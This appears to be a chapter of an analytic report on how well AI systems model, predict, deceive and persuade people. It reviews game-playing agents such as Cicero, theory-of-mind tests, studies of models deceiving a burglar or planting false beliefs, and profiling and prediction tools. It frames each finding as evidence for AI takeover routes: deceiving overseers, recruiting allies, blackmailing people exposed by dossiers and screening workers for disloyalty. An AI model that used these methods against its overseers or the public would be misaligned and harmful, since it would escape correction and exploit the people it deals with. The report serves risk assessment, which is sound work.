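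*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes agents called DORA, which were trained entirely by self-play. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 78% against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. The same method did badly in the seven-player version. A single DORA playing six copies of a bot built from human games averaged only 11% of the points, below the one seventh, or 14.3%, that equally good players would average.

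When one copy of that bot played against six DORAs, it averaged only 1.1%, so DORA was not simply weak. Two players attacking together have to agree on which of them moves and which supports, and DORA seems to have learned conventions that only its own copies shared. Even DORAs from separate training runs did badly when they played together.

The same problem arose in games against people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran a tournament of 200 games without messages, each with one bot and six people. DORA's average score was 13%, while the two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, averaged 26% and 27%. Each agent played only 50 games, but the 14-point gap between DORA and the better version of Diplodocus is nearly three times its standard error.

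Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but its training rewarded it for staying close to human habits. It rated each strategy π, a set of probabilities for the possible moves, by

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

where u(π) is the expected score, τ is a strategy that imitates people, and D measures how far π departs from τ. A large λ produces typical human play, and a small λ produces play that aims at little except winning. Diplodocus predicted the other players by assuming that they had a range of values of λ, some of them fairly large, and then chose its own moves with a small one. So it expected people to play like people without being limited to playing like them itself.

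Its human model was little more than a record of which moves people make, plus the assumption that they want to do well. This mostly predictive model, with only a minimal account of people's aims, was enough to roughly double the score.

### How much Cicero owed to persuasion

Meta's Cicero also talked with the people it played against. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. No in-game message suggested that a player thought they were playing with an AI.

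Cicero first predicted each player's moves from the board and its conversation with that player, using a method like Diplodocus's. It then chose its own best reply and looked for a move the other player could make that would help Cicero and that the player might agree to. A language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, wrote a message to fit these planned moves, and filters discarded messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

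Cicero's predictions allowed for what each player could know. If Cicero and an ally were secretly planning an attack, it predicted the victim's moves as if the victim had not heard about the plan. This resembles the kitchen example, in which an observer has to remember that the woman doesn't know her keys have moved. But Cicero had no general model of its opponents' minds. For instance, it did not directly judge whether a message was a lie, and relied instead on whether the sender would gain by breaking a promise. It also did not consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

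In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied how much communication contributed to Cicero's success. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. It would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled, because it held 99 of the 168 seats. It also finished with more supply centres than people did, on average, in each of the seven countries.

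To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's intended moves before negotiations began. They counted an attempt as successful if the player made a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. Some of this gap may reflect distrust of machines, because the researchers had told the players that bots were taking part. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. However, Cicero broke its promises less often than people did, according to an automatic, error-prone measure.

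In a separate experiment, Cicero played 180 games against copies of itself, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. Some sent ordinary messages, some sent only the parts about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Copies that sent the best kind of message gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random ones, while copies playing as France gained 2.8 more than those playing as Russia. This shows that Cicero hardly needed language to coordinate with itself. The result is weaker evidence about games with people, who might turn against a player that wrote gibberish.

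Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won through strategy, but its strategy module contained a model of how humans play, so that strategy included some knowledge of people. The Diplodocus tournament suggests that such a model matters a great deal even when players can't talk to each other. Together the two studies indicate that Cicero was good at predicting people but mediocre at persuading them. Its language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, though, so trials with newer models are a better guide to how well machines persuade.

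### Language models and hidden enemies

Social deduction games test whether players can find an enemy who is posing as a friend. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of Avalon with three good players and two evil ones. Only the evil players know who is on which side. Small teams go on quests, each member secretly plays a "pass" or "fail" card, and a single "fail" ruins the quest. The players then argue about who was responsible. A model takes the role of a good player and has to name both evil players.

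Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right pair in 18 of 25 games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Random guessing would succeed in one game in six, or about 4 of 25. The pair could rarely be identified from the quest results alone, so the models must have made good use of the discussion or the votes. With so few games, the difference between 18 and 16 means little.

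In these games, however, other language models wrote the liars' lines, following assigned tactics such as half-truths and false accusations. Saad and colleagues also trained a small model on such games. It matched Opus 5.5 on the synthetic games but identified exactly the right pair in only 7 of 20 games played by people. Those games were harder because they had six players and extra roles, so the difference between human and machine liars may explain only part of the drop.

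Other work suggests that attribution itself helps in games like this. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the game Undercover, in which five of six players receive the same secret word and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one. At first, nobody knows who the spy is, including the spy. Each player gives a clue about their own word, and then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. Agents that went straight from the clues to a decision won about 9.6% of their games as the spy. Agents that first inferred everyone's role, including their own, won about 13.8%, and adding software that checked their logic raised this to 17.1%. All the players were models from the GPT-4o generation, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning about hidden roles would help machines against people.

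### Which real conflicts resemble which games

Air combat between two fighters and missile interception most closely resemble the two-player games, because the sides want opposite things and have almost nothing to negotiate about. An AI might become excellent at such contests through simulated practice, with little knowledge of people. Guards who vary their patrol route at random are using the same strategy as the rock-paper-scissors player, and it works even if they know nothing about the burglar.

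The equilibrium guarantee is less useful to an AI that wants to take over the world. It ensures only the value of the game, which may be very low for a player in a bad position. An AI confined to a company's servers, facing people who control the electricity, might play perfectly and still lose. To win, it would need those people to make mistakes, and it might have to know them well to predict which ones. The guarantee also applies only to average results over many rounds, and an AI whose first attempt failed might not get a second.

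Programs that play better than people may also fall short of a true equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat the two-player version of DORA, and the opponent won about 90% of its games. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the programs that had defeated top players at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. In each case, though, the challengers could practise against the program, which people facing a real attack might not be able to do.

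A larger difference is that self-play requires an accurate simulator. Pluribus could simulate poker exactly because the rules are short and complete. The course of a war depends on whether soldiers obey, whether civilians panic and whether allies keep their word, so a program would need a model of people before it could practise. War also differs from poker in that both sides can be ruined and both may prefer a truce, so it is important to know what the other side would accept.

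Winning human allies, one of the main takeover routes, resembles Diplomacy, and deceiving overseers resembles playing an evil character in Avalon. Forced labour resembles the shared-kitchen game, except that the human wants the task to fail. The evidence from games suggests that an AI without a model of humans would be at a serious disadvantage in all three. But real people can do things that the rules of these games forbid, such as taking a month to reply, asking for proof of identity or shutting the AI down.

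The disadvantage might also shrink as machines became more numerous. DORA did poorly when one copy played six human-like players, but a human-like player did far worse against six copies of DORA. If AI systems ran most companies and armies by their own conventions, people might be the ones who had to learn them.

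## Tests of reasoning about other minds

Most of the programs in these games had to predict moves, which a player can often do without working out what anyone believes. Psychologists have spent decades designing tests that should require working out what someone believes. Since 2023, researchers have given such tests to many language models, but they still disagree about what passing shows.

### The Sally-Anne task

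In a 1985 study of autistic children, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced the best-known false-belief task, which they adapted from an earlier test by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. In the task, a child watches two dolls act out a short story.

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble.

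The right answer is the basket. Most three-year-olds say the box, because that is where the marble is. The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could give the right answer by reporting where it was, without thinking about Sally. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that a child who fails has followed the story.

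Another classic test uses a container with the wrong thing in it, such as a sweets tube full of pencils. The child looks inside and then has to say what a friend who has not looked will think is in the tube.

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested a series of language models on 40 written stories of these two kinds. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, about as many as a child of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, like a six-year-old, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds. Nobody had trained the models for this, and Kosinski suggested that the ability emerged as a by-product of learning language.

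Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) soon made the results look much weaker. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate. Ullman then altered the story so that she should no longer believe this. With a transparent bag, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a story about a cat, it gave a 99% probability that the man who had just taken the cat out of a basket thought it was still in there. An extra space in one prompt also changed an answer.

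Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy ones.

Kosinski responded with a much stricter test. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the version published in 2024, uses 40 tasks of eight stories each: a false-belief story, three near-copies in which the character's belief is true (for example, because she has looked in the bag), and reversed versions of all four. A model solves a task only if it correctly answers two questions about every story, 16 in all. A model that got 95% of answers right, with independent errors, would solve only about 44% of the tasks (0.95¹⁶). GPT-3.5 now solved just 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies. GPT-4 could not have reached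 this score by assuming that characters are always wrong, because it would then have failed the true-belief stories.

### Comparing models with adults

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) added tests of hints, irony, faux pas and stories in which people mislead each other. It compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with human adults. All three models, like the adults, got nearly every standard false-belief question right. GPT-4 did better than the adults on hints, irony and the misleading stories, but worse on faux pas.

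In one of the faux pas stories, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, although Jill has only just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when Strachan and colleagues asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story did not make this clear. LLaMA2 nearly always gave the right answer, that the speaker did not know, and it outscored people. When the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every question right, so its low score on the original test came from excessive caution. Further variations suggested that LLaMA2 had a general tendency to assume ignorance, which probably explains its high score, since the original test rewarded that answer.

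The same study tried alterations like Ullman's on 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but the people failed half of the alterations too. People have a theory of mind despite such failures, so the models' failures are weaker evidence against theory of mind than they first seemed.

Models can also handle more layers of belief than most conversations need. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, found that GPT-4 matched adults overall on questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows. It did better than adults on questions with six layers, and a con artist rarely needs more than two or three.

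### The pattern-matching objection

Sceptics say that models pass these tests by matching familiar patterns. Keller and Eisenmann point out that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published tests. Writing new stories only partly solves the problem, because a model may have learned the usual plot, in which something moves while a character is out of the room and the right answer is its original location. GPT-3.5 seems to have followed that plot when it gave the wrong answer about the man who had moved the cat himself.

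Researchers who study animals have faced the same difficulty for over a century. Morgan's Canon recommends explaining an animal's behaviour by a simpler mental ability whenever one would do. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang et al., 2025), a reply to Kosinski, accepts that the principle may lack justification but says it is also a mistake to ignore simple associations. It recommends testing associative learning as a rival explanation and building a case from several kinds of evidence.

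How well a model could predict real people depends on which patterns it has learned. Memorising the published tests would teach it nothing it could use on them. But a model that has learned rough rules about who has seen what could predict people well in ordinary situations and go wrong only in unusual ones.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as passes. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) traced many of the models' mistakes about transparent containers to a lack of common sense about what people can see. A model with this gap may still be able to reason about beliefs.

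Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether these models have theory of mind arises because researchers often don't specify whether a model should match people's behaviour or the computations behind it. As with the Chinese Room, the risk of takeover depends on the model's behaviour, and the computations matter mainly because they determine where that behaviour will fail.

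### Answering questions and acting on the answers

A model may correctly answer a question about what someone believes and then not use the answer. Some researchers call the ability to answer such questions literal theory of mind, and the ability to act on the answers functional theory of mind. For example, a model playing rock-paper-scissors might predict that its opponent will play rock, but then choose scissors. Van Duijn and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap" and report that models' predictions about others do not reliably indicate how the models themselves will act.

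Models can also recognise what a person knows but fail to predict what she will do. In *SimpleToM*, Gu and colleagues (2024) told models about a shopper who picks up a can of crisps and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy. Models usually said that she did not know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that she would therefore pay for the crisps.

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) turned false-belief stories into decisions. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains something extremely expensive, and the model, told that it wants to prevent the theft, must point to one of them. GPT-4 pointed the burglar to the wrong room in 98% of cases. In a similar task, it had to stick a label on one of two boxes, and it chose the misleading one every time. The much older GPT-2 XL chose roughly at random.

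Fooling this burglar takes little insight, because the model only has to name the room without the valuables. Hagendorff also wrote a harder version, in which a friend warns the model that the burglar expects a trick. The model then has to tell the truth so that the burglar, expecting a lie, will not believe it. Hagendorff found that models could do better in such complex cases when prompted to reason step by step.

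*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats Hagendorff's results as evidence of capability. It calls deception strategic only if there is evidence that a system has an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and chooses what to say for that reason. Hagendorff put the objective in the story, so the tests show that GPT-4 could choose a deceptive act when it had a stated reason to, but not whether a model would do so unprompted. Some models have done so in incidents outside such tests.

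### Planting beliefs without talking

The burglar stories require a single choice, but the tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) take several steps. In effect, the model plays Anne and has to give Sally a false belief without speaking to her. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects, put them in containers or take them out, and change settings such as the charge on a laptop. Each task lists several statements about the world and the characters' beliefs, and the model passes only if it makes all of them true.

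The characters go wherever the model sends them. They notice everything that happens in their room, and when they enter a room, they see everything there except what is inside closed containers. They never guess about what they have not seen.

Suppose that Olivia and a laptop are in an office with a desk drawer and a filing cabinet. The model has to get Olivia into the conference room and make her believe that the laptop is in the drawer when it is really in the cabinet. It can do this by putting the laptop in the drawer while she watches, sending her to the conference room, and then moving the laptop to the cabinet. If it moves the laptop to the cabinet before sending her out, she sees where the laptop goes and the plan fails.

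Second-order beliefs make planning harder. Now suppose the goal is for Olivia to be wrong about where the laptop is, and for Liam to be wrong about where Olivia thinks it is. Here is one solution.

| Move | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia thinks it is | Where Liam thinks Olivia thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the laptop in the drawer while both watch | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Send Liam to the lobby | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
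| Move the laptop to the cabinet while Olivia watches | Cabinet | Cabinet | Drawer |
| Send Olivia to the conference room | Cabinet | Cabinet | Drawer |
| Move the laptop to the cupboard | Cupboard | Cabinet | Drawer |

Liam expects Olivia to look for the laptop in the drawer, but she would look in the cabinet, and the laptop is in the cupboard. The model has to plan all this from the start because it cannot make the characters forget anything.

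Slater and colleagues wrote 24 basic goals and combined some of them to make 120 goals of varying difficulty. They set each goal in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, which gave 600 tasks. Six models attempted all of them. Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each, on a screen where they could drag characters and objects around. All forty had first passed two easy practice tasks.

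For comparison, the researchers also gave the models a question-and-answer version of each task. The model read a story in which the goal was achieved and answered questions about who believed what. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model and the human group passed.

| | Acting to create only true beliefs | Acting to create false beliefs | Answering questions about the false-belief cases |
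|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 80 | 77 |
| Humans | 89 | 55 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88 | Under 1 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86 | 0 | 7 |

GPT-5 passed about 80% of all tasks and was the only model to beat the human group. Its lead came entirely from the false-belief tasks, since people did just as well at creating true beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clear knowing-doing gap: it was the best of the six models at answering questions about false beliefs, but it could create them only about a third of the time. GPT-5 had no such gap, and it even passed 74 false-belief tasks that required action despite getting the matching questions wrong. Slater and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that a model trained heavily to act as an agent may do better on tasks that require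 action.

Both people and models had more trouble creating false beliefs than true ones, because creating a false belief requires controlling what each character misses. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, did as well as people on the true-belief tasks but created the required false beliefs in only one of 440 attempts. A model can probably pass many true-belief tasks by putting things where the goal requires while all the characters watch.

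Slater and colleagues take this difference as a good sign because it suggests that models will be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. For GPT-5, though, the difference had shrunk to 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for people. If it keeps shrinking in later models, it will offer little reassurance.

GPT-5's overall pass rate varied more across the five settings than people's did, although the underlying puzzles were the same. Its standard deviation between settings was nearly 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for people. Some of that may be chance, because each setting had only 120 tasks. But someone who understood the principle should do equally well whether a puzzle is set at a wedding or a military base, so any real difference would suggest that GPT-5 was relying partly on the wording.

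The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The human participants earned about £9 an hour, had one attempt at each task, and had little reason to care what happened to the fictional characters. They also used a different interface from the models, because people had done badly with text alone in a pilot. Slater and colleagues adapted ExploreToM, a program by Sclar and colleagues that generates question-and-answer tests and can search for the ones that are hardest for models, but they did not select especially hard puzzles. The older GPT-4o had scored as low as 9% on some sets of ExploreToM questions.

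### Coordinating with someone who knows less

An AI that relies on helpers has to account for what they do not know. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with a game for two copies of the same model. Each copy gets a profession and a list of four words. The copies cannot communicate, and they win if they pick the same word.

In one game, a tailor and a surgeon try to choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's profession, the best choice is "stitches", which suits both. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing and the tailor has to match the surgeon's choice. If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect both to pick "bicycle", the only word with no link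 to either job. The instructions always tell both players who knows what.

Fourteen models played 90 games each, or 1,260 in all. The games used ten pairs of professions, and each model played every pair under all three conditions with each of three prompts. One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third told the model to think about what the other player knew.

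Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word almost every time when both players, or only one, knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider the other player's knowledge. Most of the other models, which were mostly small or medium-sized open ones, failed more than half the time even when both players knew. They reached the expected word in about 20–30% of games when only one player knew. When neither knew, most succeeded in 10–30% of games with the most helpful prompt and almost never with the other two. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word in only 1 game in 16, so the weaker models did better than chance in some conditions.

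The models' written reasoning shows what went wrong. When neither player knew the other's profession, models often chose the word that suited their own job, as if the other player would think of it too. When only one player knew the other's profession, models often misstated or ignored what the other player knew. In some games, both copies described the situation correctly but still failed to agree, another example of the knowing-doing gap.

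Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to write the word lists. They also ran only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt, and had no human players for comparison. People might not all choose "bicycle". For example, a surgeon who saw "fabric" on the list could guess that the other player worked with cloth, and pick "stitches".

It is also easier to play with a copy of oneself than with a stranger. Two copies may share habits that nobody else has, as copies of DORA did in Diplomacy. The game is therefore a better test of whether copies of an AI could work together without exchanging messages than of how well an AI would work with people.

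### Outguessing an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated games in which a player has to work out how the other side thinks. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by shirking when the employer will not inspect. The employer is a computer program, based on how real people played, that learns from the employee's choices and allows for how its own choices will affect the employee.

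Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players, while the older GPT-4.1 earned much less. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 predict the employer's move before each choice, its average winnings rose from 18.5 to 27.8 a round, also about the human level.

With the same prompt, DeepSeek's model improved from 18.0 to 25.1, even though its predictions were no better than chance. Without the prompt it had shirked almost every time, so it may have gained simply by varying its choices. Here too, a better score does not mean the model understood its opponent better.

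The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest did not predict the player's moves, another did, and the most sophisticated also accounted for the player's predictions about it. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better.

GPT-5 had some advantages over people, since its prompt listed the previous ten rounds and it had no time limit, whereas they had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. Its opponents followed fixed methods, and even a clever method can be easy to exploit once a player has worked it out. A human opponent who kept losing might get suspicious, try something new or stop playing.

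### From test characters to real people

In nearly all these tests, the researchers supply the facts the model needs. An AI dealing with a real Olivia would have to find out for itself what she had seen, what she wanted and whom she had spoken to. o3 was weak at this in the persuasion games. Different experiments are needed to measure how well models can infer facts about real people.

Real people also do not behave like Slater's characters. Olivia might ask why she has to go to the conference room. She might come back early, check the cupboard or send Liam a message. An AI trying to deceive her would have to repair its plan as it went along, which might give it away.

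A plan to take over would require many deceptions. If each had an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row would all work would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At the human group's rate of 55%, it would be about 0.3%. Yet people have kept elaborate frauds going for years, so a score in this test does not translate directly into success at deception. Real deceivers can choose when and whom to deceive, and can often explain away a mistake, as could an AI. The calculation is therefore more useful as a warning against mistaking a high average for reliability than as an estimate of an AI's chances.

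The tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot. A model that passes a varied set of new tasks, including ones that obvious shortcuts can't solve, can keep track of who knows what, at least when it has the facts. A failure may have causes other than inability, such as GPT-4's caution about Lisa and the curtains. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, although Slater and colleagues saw no sign of this.

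Most of these models are also out of date. Kosinski, Ullman, Hagendorff, and Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 and older systems. GPT-5, the strongest model in the studies by Slater and Sohail and their colleagues, dates from August 2025. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, cites several later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's latest model either. The Avalon games described earlier did include models from late 2026, whose good results fit the general improvement since 2023. But Avalon measures how well a model spots liars, which is a different skill from planting beliefs. Newer models can probably still do what the older ones could, and they may also succeed where the older ones failed.

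## Experiments on reading and predicting individual people

### Telling when someone is lying

Real people can withhold facts or lie, unlike characters in a test, who believe whatever the story implies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI systems, therefore built a game in which a target with a hidden trait was told either to be honest or to lie. Humans and 35 AI models tried to judge the truth across 5,060 conversations. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the humans were right 53% of the time and the best standard model about 57%. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, reached up to 74% after special training.

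Guessing between two equally common answers is right 50% of the time. The human judges barely beat that, and the best standard model did only slightly better than they did. The human score fits a 2006 analysis of about 200 studies, in which the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people could tell lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The trained model did far better, but a ruler who used it to find disloyal workers would still make many mistakes. Suppose an AI rules 1,000 workers, 50 of whom are secretly disloyal, and its judgements are right 74% of the time for loyal and disloyal workers alike. It will flag 0.74 × 50 = 37 disloyal workers and 0.26 × 950 = 247 loyal ones. Only 37 of the 284 people it flags, or 13%, are disloyal. The list would still help it decide whom to watch, since it contains about three-quarters of the disloyal workers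 and less than a third of the workforce. Questioning everyone again might not shorten the list much, because a loyal but nervous worker would probably look guilty each time.

It is also unclear how far the special training would carry over to other situations. A model trained on one game can learn how people tend to lie in that game, where little is at stake. The small model that learned to spot liars in synthetic Avalon games did much worse on games between people.

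AI systems may be better at getting people to reveal secrets than at judging whether they are telling the truth. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, Gausen (2025) described AI systems as "superhuman" at extracting secret information, based on social deduction games with 16,000 people who had an incentive not to share information if they were talking to an AI. The talk did not give the scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. But the result does suggest that o3's reluctance to ask questions in the persuasion games was a weakness of one model in one setting.

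### Finding out about people without asking them

People who lie in a conversation still can't control everything that they and their relatives have ever put online. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments by real Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as where they lived and what they earned. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. One clue they describe is a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre Melbourne is known for.

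GPT-4 had only the text that researchers gave it, but agents can now search for more. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. AI agents answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the time a human would have needed to do the same work was 30 hours.

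The agent had to deduce some of its findings from indirect evidence. It worked out one man's home address from a family email domain, which encoded the street and house number. It pieced together the dates of another volunteer's relationships and found that two overlapped, exposing an affair the volunteer had thought "well hidden". It also guessed at unlisted web addresses and inferred time zones from the records that programmers leave when they save changes to their code.

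The agent only occasionally found secrets of this kind, and the 30-hour figure is the volunteers' guess. The study still matters for routes to takeover that depend on recruiting people. A blackmailer with proof of an affair needs only a rough idea of how the victim will react. The low cost also makes it practical to investigate many people and approach only those with something to hide. Paleka and colleagues point out that the high cost of investigations used to protect ordinary people, because nobody thought them worth the expense.

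### Centaur

A dossier can show what someone has done, but to use people, an AI also has to predict what they will do. The most ambitious attempt to build a general predictor of human choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025).

They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. In a gambling experiment, for example, the transcript contains the instructions, followed by each choice of slot machine and the points it earned. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to predict the choices in these transcripts.

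Binz and colleagues held back some of the participants and tested Centaur on them. They scored each prediction with the penalty from the example of the letter about the bypass, but used natural logarithms, −ln(p). Centaur's average penalty was 0.44. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56. Turning the penalties back into probabilities gives

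e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64, e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57 and e^(−0.58) ≈ 0.56.

Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The lead is modest, but Centaur achieved it as a single system across tasks that normally each need their own model.

Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets. Another had three options where the training data had only two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover.

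Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of the human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions in some of the transcripts. In one version, the new instructions were to always answer "J". A person would have done so, but Centaur kept predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions, and in some tasks it still predicted them better than the specialised models did.

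This is probably because Centaur sees all of a person's earlier choices in a session before it predicts the next one. Someone who has chosen the left-hand slot machine eight times in a row will probably choose it again, regardless of the instructions. A predictor can use such habits without representing what the person is trying to do.

A predictor like this could be very useful to an AI managing people who do routine work, because routine work produces long records of similar choices. It would be less useful for predicting whether an official will approve an unusual request. Psychologists also usually give participants a goal, whereas people outside the laboratory often choose their own. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that language models differ from people in how they choose their own goals, so a model that predicted people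 from what it would do in their place could start by assuming the wrong goals.

### Digital twins

Centaur learns about a person from their choices in a single experiment. A digital twin is a language model given much more information about one person, such as an interview or the answers to a long questionnaire, to predict that person's answers to new questions. Companies hope to use twins in market research, and social scientists hope to use them in place of some volunteers.

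Early results looked impressive. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used long interviews with 1,052 people to build digital twins, language models set up to answer as each person would. Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions each. These twins were right 71.7% of the time on questions they had not seen. People don't always repeat their own answers when asked the same questions twice. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, put the twins' score at 87.7% of people's own consistency, which implies that people repeat their answers about 82% of the time.

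High accuracy can hide complete ignorance about individuals, however. Suppose that 70 of 100 workers would obey an order and 30 would refuse. Twins that all predict "obey" are right about 70% of the workers but can't identify a single person who would refuse. Now suppose that the twins predict exactly 30 refusals but assign them to workers at random. They get the group exactly right, and they are still right about

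0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the individuals, although they know nothing about any of them. Wang and colleagues make the same point about experiments. If a researcher shuffled the twins' answers among the people in each group, the average effect of the treatment would stay the same, and all the information about individuals would disappear.

To test whether twins capture differences between individuals, researchers check, for each question, whether the people who gave above-average answers have twins that did too. The usual measure is the correlation, r, which is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's and 0 if they show no such pattern. In 19 studies with 164 outcomes, Tianyi Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 for twins built from Toubia's questionnaire. At that correlation, a simple prediction from the twins' answers accounts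 for 0.2² = 4% of the variation between people. The twins did only modestly better than a language model with no information about the individuals.

Later studies found much the same. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used six newer models to build twins from the same data. Overall accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, close to the original result, but most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30. On about half the tasks, the twins were no better than a random baseline. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 behavioural studies and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but showed little about who differed from the average. They suspected that the tasks had too little to do with the information about each person, so they added a study of what Americans think the opposing political party believes about them, where a person's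 own party should matter a lot. Newer models and richer information improved some results in that study, but not reliably enough for researchers to use fewer human participants.

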